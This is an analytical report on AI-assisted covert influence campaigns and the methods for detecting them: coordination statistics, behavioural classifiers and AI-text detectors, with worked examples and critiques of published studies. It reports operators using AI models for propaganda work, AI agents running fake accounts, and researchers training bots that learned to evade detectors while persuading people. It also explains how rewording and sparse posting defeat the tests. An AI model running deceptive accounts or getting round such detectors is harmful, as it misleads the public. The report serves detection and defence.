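Operators now also use AI for internal paperwork, since a manager who demands 20 posts a day wants to know that they have appeared. The Sneer Review users had ChatGPT draft what seems to be an internal performance review, describing how they had set up and run the operation. Investigators can use such a document to learn how the work was organised, which is rarely clear from the public posts. It is poor evidence that the operation succeeded, because staff want their reviews to go well.

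One of the Sneer Review users claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department. OpenAI could not verify this, and later evidence points towards a contractor. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the social media analysis firm Graphika, found X accounts using the same tactic for contradictory causes. Some supported China, some opposed it, and others campaigned for Russia, the Iranian opposition or India's ruling party. A business with several clients would explain the mixture. The department could still have been one of those clients, and different operators may have used the same tactic.

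The operator in the Central African Republic went furthest in using AI to manage people. Claude wrote job descriptions, a three-strikes dismissal process, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator then had Claude score the staff's articles and recommend which employees to keep and which to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and continued.

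These employees worked for a real radio station, so a search for fake accounts would not have found them. Anthropic began investigating after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the mercenary group and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a Wagner influence unit that probably came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023, and called the operation state-directed. Pro-Russian scripts alone would have supported only a much weaker claim.

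### Campaigns run by AI agents

In most of these campaigns, a person had to move material from one stage to the next. An AI agent, a program that can operate other software and complete a series of tasks without constant prompting, may make that unnecessary. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* summarises a September 2026 New York Times report that agents had run thousands of fake accounts in influence campaigns. US officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating the message. US intelligence agencies and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

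One of the firms was IntelEye, founded in Tel Aviv by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It used DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli election. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and said it was studying how people could misuse such models, to improve detection. Posting on both sides would suit an experiment, a demonstration for customers or an attempt to inflame an argument, but in each case real users were arguing with invented ones.

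Sellek's account also suggests that "every stage" is too strong for IntelEye. People had to find a supplier and pay for the 10,000 accounts that the company handed over to the agents, only about 1,000 of which worked. They also had to pick the model and set the agents to work on Israeli politics.

People have also kept the job of approving content. Anthropic found a network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, whose members used a shared agent with its own memory files. The agent could keep producing content without anyone directing each session, but correctors and managers still reviewed the output and a committee approved it. People who answer to a client or a party leadership probably want to check the content they will be held responsible for.

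On this evidence, people still choose the target, provide the money, obtain some of the accounts and decide what is acceptable. Posting is the easiest job to automate, and it is what Rally Forge hired teenagers and the Moldovan network hired its participants to do. Automating it could make campaigns harder to investigate, because reporters exposed the Moldovan network by joining it, and a campaign run by agents hires few people. If the agents use an open-weight model, investigators also have no developer's log to consult.

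Some operators who use AI work on a smaller scale. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes an Iran-based operation with four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, some posing as everyday Americans. A small team could run 35 accounts by hand.

### More posts or better ones

Researchers disagree about what operators have gained from AI tools. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded in November 2025 that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but that the material was still poor and rarely found an audience. Their examples include CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and sometimes left the AI prompt in the published article. Another network, very likely in China, used AI to disguise articles from the state broadcaster CGTN but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

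Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* argues nearly the opposite. The firm tracked pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and found that their post volume fell by half. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among the pro-Russian accounts and doubled among the pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two. Both groups posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian accounts went silent for a long stretch each day, as a person would while sleeping.

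Graphika's evidence consists of nine case studies of campaigns that investigators had already exposed. Careless campaigns are easier to catch, so the sample probably overstates how common carelessness is, although Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call it representative. Two Six Technologies' data is better for judging a trend because the firm used machine-learning models to look for suspicious accounts, whether or not anyone had exposed the network behind them, and measured the same things in each of the three years.

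Its data are also narrower. Two Six Technologies looked only at X. It excluded throwaway accounts that push a single story, as well as accounts that comment on another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. The data don't cover CopyCop's websites or the YouTube channels in Graphika's study, so posts on X could have halved while total output grew.

Two Six Technologies reports that its models had an average precision of 86% and recall of 83%, so about 14 of every 100 accounts they flagged did not belong in the sample, and they missed about 17 of every 100 that did. Some of the wrongly flagged accounts may belong to sincere supporters of Russia or China, who post at human speed. If their share grew over the three years, the sample would look more human even if operators changed nothing. X may also have become quicker to remove the fastest and most repetitive accounts,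 leaving the slower ones in the sample. Two Six provides its full report only on request, so a reader of the public summary cannot tell how well the company dealt with these possibilities.

The trend also does not show what AI contributed. Two Six Technologies says the accounts are "probably" using AI to translate, which is reasonable, but it did not observe them using it. It also thinks that few operators use agents to create accounts, partly because the number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. But the number would also stay steady if agents replaced accounts as fast as X removed them. The study covers only pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts, so it could not test what the Times reported about Iran and Israel.

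Two Six sells this kind of analysis, and customers have more reason to buy it if fake accounts are becoming harder to spot. Graphika sells similar services, so its critical assessment of the quality of AI campaigns went somewhat against its commercial interest.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as quality. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy of Graphika judged whether the writing, voices and pictures were convincing. Two Six Technologies counted images and languages and measured the timing of posts. A crude AI cartoon counts against a campaign in Graphika's assessment but raises the share of posts with images in Two Six's.

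An operator can also pursue volume and variety at once. Doppelganger is a Russian campaign known for imitating real news websites. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the organisations behind it kept producing crude advertisements in bulk while starting separate campaigns with more varied material and more flexible targeting. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) also accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of such campaigns, but she considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

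The most likely explanation is that AI has made it easier both to produce more content and to polish it, and that operators focus on whichever their managers reward. A quota of 20 posts a day encourages volume. A covert campaign also needs its accounts to pass for real people, but neither Graphika nor Two Six tested whether ordinary readers could tell the difference.

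## Testing whether accounts are coordinated

Tests for coordination compare accounts with one another, because an account can look genuine on its own and still behave suspiciously like twenty others. Anyone who can collect enough public posts can run these tests, without login records or an AI developer's logs.

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), Pacheco, Hui and colleagues set out a procedure that later researchers have largely kept. It starts with a guess about what a campaign's accounts would have in common that independent people would not. The guess determines the trace, which is the kind of behaviour the analyst compares, such as shared links, images, near-identical text or posting times. The analyst then works through these steps:

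1. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a link.
3. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
4. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Discard pairs that are no more similar than chance would make them.
6. Group the accounts that are still connected into clusters.
7. Read the clusters' posts and profiles by hand.

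Choosing a trace can take some ingenuity. For tweets about the Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues compared images by colour rather than by address, because Twitter gives every upload a new address. They matched one picture across 59 addresses, even where someone had cropped or brightened it. To find accounts promoting cryptocurrencies, they compared posting times in half-hour slots. Shorter slots would have produced far fewer matches, and day-long ones would have matched unconnected people.

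### A worked example

Suppose five accounts are arguing about a proposed bypass. Between them they share a newspaper article, three posts from little-known blogs and the minutes of a council meeting.

| Account | Newspaper | Blog post 1 | Blog post 2 | Blog post 3 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cara | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
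| Eli | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, weight each item as follows, where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item:

weight = ln(1 + N ÷ n)

All five accounts shared the newspaper article, so its weight is ln(1 + 5 ÷ 5) = 0.693. Two accounts shared each blog post, so each post has a weight of 1.253. Only Cara shared the minutes, which have a weight of 1.792. Multiplying Ana's counts by these weights changes her row to 0.693, 1.253, 1.253, 1.253 and 0.

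The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their weighted rows. If the entries in one row are a₁, a₂ and so on, and those in the other are b₁, b₂ and so on, then:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

The result is 0 for accounts with no item in common and 1 for accounts that share the same items in the same proportions. Ana and Dev have only the newspaper article in common, so their similarity is 0.480 ÷ (2.278 × 0.693), or 0.30. Without the weights it would be 0.50.

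Ana and Ben score 1.00, as one would hope. Unfortunately, so do Dev and Eli, who each shared one article that everybody else shared too. To see how often chance would produce such matches, imagine writing each of the 13 shares on a card, shuffling the cards and dealing them out again. Ana still gets four cards and Dev gets one, and six cards still carry the newspaper article. Silva and colleagues approximate this by drawing B = 100,000 random samples for each pair and counting the number, β, in which the two accounts come out at least as similar as they really were:

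p = (1 + β) ÷ (1 + B)

A low p means that chance rarely produces so close a match. The example is small enough to count every possible deal. Dev and Eli match perfectly in 23% of them, and Ana and Ben in only 1.6%. All the other pairs are also well within what chance would produce, so a cutoff of 5% leaves one connection, between Ana and Ben. Cara's similarity to Dev and Eli is 0.61, so a cutoff of 0.6 based on similarity alone would have put those three in a cluster bigger than the pair that deserves attention.

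Silva and colleagues found the same problem in data from a Cuban campaign, where two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the busier one, because accounts that use hundreds of popular hashtags are bound to overlap.

A low p doesn't prove coordination, because a thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, and about 5,000 of those would have a p below 0.01 by chance. Silva and colleagues don't correct for this, and use the values only to rank accounts by how suspicious they are. In the last step, an analyst reads the posts and might find an innocent explanation, such as Ana and Ben being married, or further evidence of coordination. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), for example, describes a cluster of accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags and also had usernames beginning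 with the same prefix.

The ranking works much better on some campaigns than on others. Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of their method on nine campaigns that a platform had already identified. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best version combined evidence from retweets, hashtags and links, and averaged about 0.75. It was almost perfect on a Venezuelan campaign and scored 0.97 on the Cuban one, but it scored only 0.34 on one from Iran, where it tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than campaign accounts.

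Those scores cover only accounts that were active enough to test, which was about half of the campaigns' accounts and only 124 of 699 in a Chinese campaign. Silva and colleagues also ignored any item that fewer than ten accounts had used. This makes the statistics more reliable, but the test would miss nine accounts promoting their own obscure website.

### Paid people and reworded posts

A bot detector can correctly label a paid poster's account as human, because a person runs it, but that label doesn't help an investigator determine whether the account is coordinated with others. Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores for three of their case studies, and in two of them most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores.

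Searching for matching text can identify paid people who copy and paste their messages. This worked on the teenagers paid by Rally Forge, and CNetS's *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives* (2020) examines their identical messages. Cyborg propaganda, in which people post AI-generated messages, removes that repetition.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) mixed real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels about the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran with posts from campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. A language model wrote the invented channels' posts, which were mostly ordinary commentary with a fictional story inserted one to four times a day. The researchers published none of these posts on Telegram. Because they knew which channels were fake, they could score each coordination test without relying on a platform's judgement.

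| Test | Campaign it caught | AUC | Campaign it missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Posts reworded by AI | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts with a common link | 1.00 | Posts without links | No better than guessing |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |

A fourth test compared the meaning of posts using sentence embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, even in different languages. It detected every campaign whose channels pushed the story four times a day, including those that wrote half their posts in Russian and half in English.

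The method was much less useful at one post a day. AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. The others would have been genuine channels that resembled each other even more closely than the campaign channels did. A campaign that posts infrequently can therefore pass all four tests, so passing them does not show that the accounts are independent.

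The test of meaning also depends on ordinary people writing differently from one another. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the real channels with simulated ones, all written by the same language model, the test's AUC fell to about 0.6 even for a loud campaign. The simulated background was about 40 times more uniform than the real one. Real users won't all use one model with the same instructions, so the simulation exaggerates the problem, but the test will probably get weaker as more people have AI write their posts.

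### Following what accounts do

Wording is easy to change, so some researchers ignore it and model the order in which an account does things. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts around the 2016 US election. Their method judges each account separately, so a positive result shows that an account behaves like the agency's accounts did, but not whether it acts together with others.

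They sorted each moment in an account's history into one of 12 situations, such as having just received a reply that disagreed. They then recorded which of six actions came next, such as starting a thread or waiting for a reply. The result is the account's "behavioural policy", a table of 72 probabilities:

probability of an action in a situation = times the account took that action in that situation ÷ times it was in that situation

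An account that received 20 hostile replies and responded to 15 of them by starting a new thread would have 0.75 in that cell. Schneider and colleagues also estimated the tables with two machine-learning methods. The more successful, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains one model to imitate the account and another to detect the imitation. They then used the tables in a standard classifier to separate the agency's accounts from ordinary ones.

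Reddit had named 944 accounts, but 797 had no visible activity left and others had too little, so the study used 99. In each of 25 runs, the researchers matched these with 99 ordinary accounts from a pool of 11,965, chosen for having histories of similar length. For comparison, they ran one classifier on the text of the posts and another on the output of BLOC, an older method that turns actions and pauses into strings of letters.

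The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged accounts that really belong to the campaign) with recall (the share of the campaign's accounts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Schneider and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for the agency's accounts and for ordinary ones. With full histories, the best behavioural method scored 94.9% and the text classifier 91.2%. The gap was much larger when the classifiers saw only an account's first three actions, with simple frequencies scoring 91.4% and text 74.2%. Detecting accounts that early would let a platform act before they had an audience. However, the elaborate modelling added little. After ten actions, BLOC scored 89.8% and the three behavioural methods scored between 89.5% and 90.2%.

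The agency's accounts stood out mainly because they seldom replied to anyone. Half of them mostly started threads, and another 31 mostly commented directly on the opening post. The classifiers always missed three accounts, all of which replied more. The method may not transfer to other campaigns, because Rally Forge's teenagers mostly replied to news stories and the Sneer Review accounts replied to one another. Schneider and colleagues studied a single campaign, so their 94.9% does not measure performance on an unseen one.

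Paid posters who use their personal accounts are also hard to detect, because their histories are largely genuine. The study's closest test simulated hijacked accounts by starting with an ordinary user's behaviour and switching to a troll's. When a tenth of the history was ordinary, the behavioural method scored 90.1% and the text method 88.1%. When half was ordinary, the behavioural method lost its lead, scoring 86.1% to the text method's 86.6%. Someone with years of real posts and a month of paid ones would presumably be even harder to detect.

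The result also looks better than it should because the test used equal numbers of trolls and ordinary users. After ten actions, the best behavioural method caught 89% of the agency's accounts and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. If one account in a thousand on a platform belonged to a campaign, those rates would produce about 89 correct detections and 8,500 false alarms for every 100,000 accounts, so only about 1% of the flagged accounts would be trolls.

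### Campaigns that nobody has caught yet

Detectors work much better on campaigns they were trained on than on new ones. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) trained a detector on the collective activity of ten campaigns that Twitter had taken down and four legitimate communities. On later activity from the same campaigns, its F1 reached 0.98. On new campaigns, its best F1 was 0.71, with four in ten alarms false. Campaigns made up a quarter of the groups in that test. When they made up a tenth, about seven in ten alarms were false, although that version of the detector had also been trained on fewer campaigns.

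*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), by Tian and Rizoiu, reports a steeper drop for detectors based on what accounts post, how the posts spread, or both. Their average F1 was between 0.84 and 0.92 when the training and test data came from the same state, and between 0.52 and 0.55 when they came from different states. No operator in the archived data was trying to evade these particular detectors, so the drop comes from differences between campaigns.

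Tian and Rizoiu then tried to train a better detector using simulated accounts based on the behaviour of real campaigns. The accounts were trained to avoid a detector while it was trained to catch them. Some accounts were also rewarded for attracting reactions, which led them to adopt the rapid, emotional retweeting typical of the archived campaigns and made them easier to catch. The final detector, trained on all the simulated accounts from the easiest to the hardest, scored 0.81 on states it had not been trained on, compared with 0.62 for a detector trained only on the archives.

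That is a considerable improvement, but the simulated accounts are still variations on campaigns that Twitter caught, and they could control only a post's emotion, its timing and whether it was a retweet. A campaign that hires genuine supporters to post twice a week might not resemble any of them.

Almost all of this research has the same weakness. Researchers rarely know who belonged to a campaign, so they treat the accounts a platform removed as the campaign and a sample of the rest as ordinary users. The detector learns to recognise the kinds of accounts the platform already caught. Researchers then test it on more accounts from the same removals, so failing to detect accounts that the platform also missed does not lower its score.

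Suppose a campaign has 100 accounts and the platform removes 60 of them. A new detector finds 57 of those 60, but only 10 of the 40 that the platform missed. Its published recall, measured only on the removed accounts, would be 95%, while its true recall would be 67%.

Bad labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. If some of the 40 missed accounts end up in the sample of ordinary users and the detector correctly flags them, the researchers will count those as false alarms. And if the platform removed innocent people, the detector may learn to repeat the mistake. Schneider and colleagues read the posts of the three accounts their classifiers always missed and found no clear sign of a Russian campaign. Reddit may have linked these accounts to the agency through data that outsiders cannot see, such as IP addresses, or it may have linked them by mistake.

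Antonakaki and Ioannidis inserted invented campaigns into real data, which avoids the problem of labels. But researchers who do this have to decide how a campaign behaves, and a real operator may act differently.

### Whether people can spot the accounts

Ordinary users notice things that a detector may not measure, such as a joke that isn't funny, so their suspicions might be useful. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed an experiment on a purpose-built social network with 305 accounts. Of these, 225 belonged to people recruited in the United States through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 80 were bots divided among four campaigns on subjects such as a wealth tax and genetically modified food. The bots had learned by trial and error to persuade people while avoiding an automatic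 detector.

The experiment lasted five days, and participants were supposed to spend at least half an hour a day on the network. At the end of each day, they reported any accounts they thought were bots. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, but nobody told them whether they had been right. Only 86 of the 225 participants took an active part.

The participants did not get better at it over the five days. They never reported 38 of the 80 bots, mainly because they reported so few accounts at all. Agreement between them was informative, however:

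| Times reported | Accounts | Share that were bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 228 | 17% |
| 1 | 30 | 47% |
| 2 | 19 | 63% |
| 4 | 7 | 86% |

La Gatta and colleagues combined the reports into a single verdict on each account, giving more weight to participants who had proved more accurate. These verdicts had an F1 of 0.582 and a precision of 0.672. With equal weights, the F1 was 0.549. A platform could weight reports this way only if it regularly checked how accurate its users were.

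One of the AI detectors labeled every account a bot and still beat the crowd, with an F1 score of 0.678, because roughly half the accounts in that comparison were bots. The same detector would be useless on a real network, so an F1 score means little unless the reader knows what share of the test accounts were bots.

La Gatta and colleagues also combined the human reports with AI detectors they had retrained on data from the experiment. They report an F1 of 0.801 for the best combination, but this must be a mistake, because they give its precision as 0.741 and its recall as 0.746, and an F1 score can never be higher than the average of the two. The next-best combination scored 0.761, only slightly more than the 0.749 of the best AI detector alone. Adding people did reduce false alarms, raising the highest precision that any combination achieved from 0.831 to 0.871.

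The sample was unusual, since 84% of those recruited were men and nearly all had a degree. The bigger limitation for mixed campaigns is that every fake account in the experiment was a bot, so the results do not show whether people can recognise a neighbour who is paid to post. Such a person's posts may contain no sign of the payment.

### Fans, activists and party volunteers

Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days on which their detector most often mistook a legitimate community for a campaign. The errors on three of those days were easy to explain, because hundreds of politicians had posted about the same event at the same time, with the same hashtags. Members of the US Congress were reacting to the State of the Union address on one day and to the president's declaration of a national emergency on another, and British members of parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday on the third.

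Accounts can share more of the same links than chance predicts without being coordinated. Shuffling the links among accounts shows how much overlap to expect if people picked links at random, but people don't pick them that way. Supporters of a football club share clips of the same goal, and opponents of a bypass find the same three blogs. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes no account of topics or communities, so an overlap may reflect shared interests. A fairer comparison would be with a similar group that nobody suspects. If opponents of another bypass overlap just as much, the first group's overlap is no evidence of a common plan.

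Such errors may also fall mainly on one political side. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their test of meaning to catch 80% of a quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged about 17% of the genuine channels. It flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. A test based on similar wording, which they ran on posts from the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact percentages mean little. But an investigator who used only one of these tests could have been misled about which side's channels were coordinated.

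A successful campaign makes the problem worse, because the people it persuades repeat its message. In the simulated Telegram, 10 to 15 ordinary channels in each run restated a campaign's story in their own words after the campaign's posts entered their feeds. Many of these channels were then among the false alarms.

Activists and party volunteers are a different case because they often do coordinate. One cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found contained 404 accounts that posted the same sequences of hashtags on a single day. The tweets came from Backfire Trump, an app that posted a message to Donald Trump from its users' accounts whenever someone died from gun violence. The method correctly detected a common plan, but it could not show whether the account holders were sincere. Pacheco and colleagues stress that it reveals neither intent nor authenticity. Party members who all share a graphic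 at seven o'clock would produce an equally convincing cluster.

The misspelt hashtags that the curators gave out in Moldova are better evidence of coordination than a correctly spelt slogan, because independent supporters would rarely make the same mistake. But a sincere supporter could have copied the misspelling from somebody else's post.

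## Testing whether the text was written by AI, and what that proves

An AI-text detector scores a text for how likely it is that a language model wrote it. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or part of a word), so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. These detectors run the text through their own language model, average how likely each token was, and compare the average with a threshold. Binoculars, a detector that researchers often use, compares the predictions of two models. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing.

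Neither method finds anything that only a machine could have written, so people who write predictably can get machine-like scores. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a test of seven detectors on English-exam essays by Chinese students. One detector labelled nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated, apparently because the students used simple, common words.

### Short, edited and translated posts

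A predictability score is an average, and an average over a few words varies more than one over many. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out what this does to a detector with a fixed threshold. If the threshold produces a known false-positive rate (the share of human texts it wrongly flags) at length n₀, the rate at length n is:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the average human score at length n₀. If the detector flags 1% of human texts at that length, z is 2.33. Cutting the text from 200 tokens to 50 halves z to 1.16, and the detector then flags 12% of human texts.

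The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length. This is true for Binoculars. In a test on news, reviews and Wikipedia articles, its threshold was meant to flag 5% of human passages but flagged 29% of the 10-token ones. A simpler detector flagged only 1% of these 10-token passages because it scored short human passages as less predictable, but it also became worse at catching AI text.

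Setting a separate threshold for each text length brings false positives back to 5%, but shorter passages still contain less evidence, so more AI text goes undetected. With these thresholds, Binoculars caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens, 22% at 50 and 11% at 10. A full 280-character post on X has roughly 60 tokens.

Some researchers exclude short texts. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) uses a detector that scores only texts of at least 200 characters, and even then the detector did not reliably identify machine-written comments. If a campaign mostly posts one-line replies, a minimum length removes most of its posts from the sample.

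Editing causes a different problem, because a text can be partly human and partly AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports tests of two commercial detectors on research abstracts. When AI had only polished human-written abstracts, GPTZero flagged 38–49% of them and Pangram flagged 64–80%. When software had reworked AI-written abstracts to sound human, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. A human text lightly edited by AI can therefore be more likely to be flagged than a disguised text that AI wrote.

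Some detectors have a "mixed" label for text that appears to be partly human-written and partly AI-generated. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave the full "AI" label to essays written before ChatGPT, but Pangram made many more mistakes when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels. Anyone who reports a percentage of AI-generated posts should say which labels they counted.

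When someone uses a chatbot to translate their post, the model chooses the words but the argument is still theirs. A detector may correctly flag the wording as AI-generated, but an investigator can't determine from that who had the idea. The users behind Trolling Stone translated articles this way, and an immigrant joining a local discussion might do the same.

### Error rates on social media posts

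Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detectors against what a moderately skilled operator might do. They collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on subjects such as abortion and Brexit, and had AI models write posts on the same subjects. In one test, GPT-4o wrote from a short description of a topic and an opinion. In another, it reworded human tweets, much as the Moldovan participants used ChatGPT to reword their assigned text. The researchers also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 2,000 ordinary tweets. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26, depending on the model.

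The table shows the share of posts that each detector and a group of human readers identified correctly. The automated tests used equal numbers of human and AI posts, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | GPT-4o, from a description | GPT-4o, rewording a tweet | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 62.3% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars | 56.9% | 52.6% | 49.9% |
| Classifier trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 86.7% | 71.6% |
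| Human readers | 61.2% | Not tested | 53.9% |

GPTZero did well only when the operator put no effort into generating the posts. The specially trained classifier did better throughout, but training it requires many posts known to come from the operator's own model, which an investigator rarely has. Classifiers trained on posts from the ordinary models scored only 50–56% on posts from the fine-tuned versions.

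Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about detection in *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*. They had nine open-weight models reply to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained classifiers to tell these replies from human ones. The classifiers were right at least 87% of the time, and still 70–80% of the time after the researchers adjusted the models to sound more human. Most models' replies were too long and had too many hashtags, and many models were less rude than real users.

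However, these classifiers were also trained on text from the same models they were tested on, so the 70–80% is comparable to the 71.6% in the table, not to GPTZero's 49.4%. Both studies found that AI posts still differ from human ones, but an investigator who doesn't know which model wrote the posts may be unable to use the difference. Both studies used models that are now at least a year old.

Asking a chatbot whether a post is AI-written does not settle the question. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), the newest models tested as detectors missed 13.4% of texts by models of their own generation, which were harder to detect than texts by older models. Human readers did worse in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), correctly identifying 67% of human-written posts but only 43% of AI-altered ones.

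A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how often a detector flags human writing as AI-generated. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an older OpenAI detector flagged 1.7% of 59,947 Reddit posts, including 1.9% of those by writers who were probably autistic and 1.5% of those by others. Some of the flagged posts may have been AI-generated. When Dawkins and colleagues tried an OpenAI detector of the same type on tweets, its accuracy in one test was only 38%. With equal numbers of human and AI posts, accuracy that low means it wrongly flagged at least 24% of the human ones. A false-positive rate measured on Reddit may therefore be far below the rate on X.

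*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports better results for GPTZero and Pangram, which made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts from a public benchmark. But only 50 of the human texts were Reddit posts, and a detector that wrongly flags nearly 6% of human-written Reddit posts as AI would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 50 right.

### How many flagged posts belong to a campaign

As with the coordination tests, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when campaign posts are rare. Suppose there are one million posts about a subject and 1% of them come from a campaign that uses AI. The detector catches 90% of the campaign's posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

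- Campaign posts flagged: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- Other posts flagged: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800
- Share of flags that are right: 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 19,800) = 31%

The detector classifies 98% of all posts correctly, but more than two-thirds of the posts it flags are unrelated to the campaign.

In the example so far, everyone outside the campaign writes their own posts, and AI writes all of the campaign's. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time, then adds a perfect detector.

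| Situation | Campaign posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Share from the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Paid posters write half the campaign's posts by hand | 4,600 | 19,800 | 19% |
| Genuine users have AI write a tenth of theirs | 9,000 | 106,920 | 8% |
| The same, with a detector that makes no mistakes | 10,000 | 99,000 | 9% |

In the third case, 85% of the flagged posts are AI-generated, but most of them come from ordinary people using AI. Removing all of the detector's errors would barely help identify the campaign's posts, because no detector of AI text can tell whether a campaign or an ordinary person used the chatbot.

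The assumed error rates are also too low for short posts. At the rates Janga and Zhan measured for Binoculars on 50-token passages, only about 4% of flags would be correct, even if no genuine user used AI to write.

Published precision figures need the same care. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), which covers the run-up to the 2024 US election, reports a precision of 0.87 to 0.97 for its AI-text detector on validation data. But even the detector in the example would have a precision of 98% on a test set where half the posts came from the campaign.

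### Combining scores across users, time and topics

An investigator can look for repeated flags instead of relying on one, but a detector's errors aren't random. If they were, and 2% of human-written posts were wrongly flagged, an innocent user would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of having at least five of ten posts flagged. In practice, a detector that mistakes someone's style for AI will probably do so again, and a genuine user who has a chatbot tidy every post may be flagged every time. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that false positives clustered on particular websites, possibly because the sites' templates triggered the detector.

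*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in PLOS ONE in November, introduces a method based on such patterns. A detector first scores each message. The method then combines the scores by user, period and topic to look for "micro-campaigns", such as a burst of AI-like messages on a subject that has just emerged.

To test the combined method, Grimme had a GPT model write messages and inserted them into streams of real ones. The best detector he compared was based on RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. The method recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. This is good evidence that combining scores can work, because Grimme knew which messages he had added. It is weaker evidence about campaigns that use a fine-tuned model or pay people to write some of the posts, since either could blur the pattern.

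Grimme then applied the method to data from the 2024 US presidential election and reported increasing amounts of AI-generated content, as well as coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. But nobody has a list of which real messages were AI-generated or part of a campaign, so the election data cannot confirm the method as the synthetic tests did. AI-generated text would also have increased if ordinary users had taken up chatbots that year, and a news event can make many of them post about a new topic at once.

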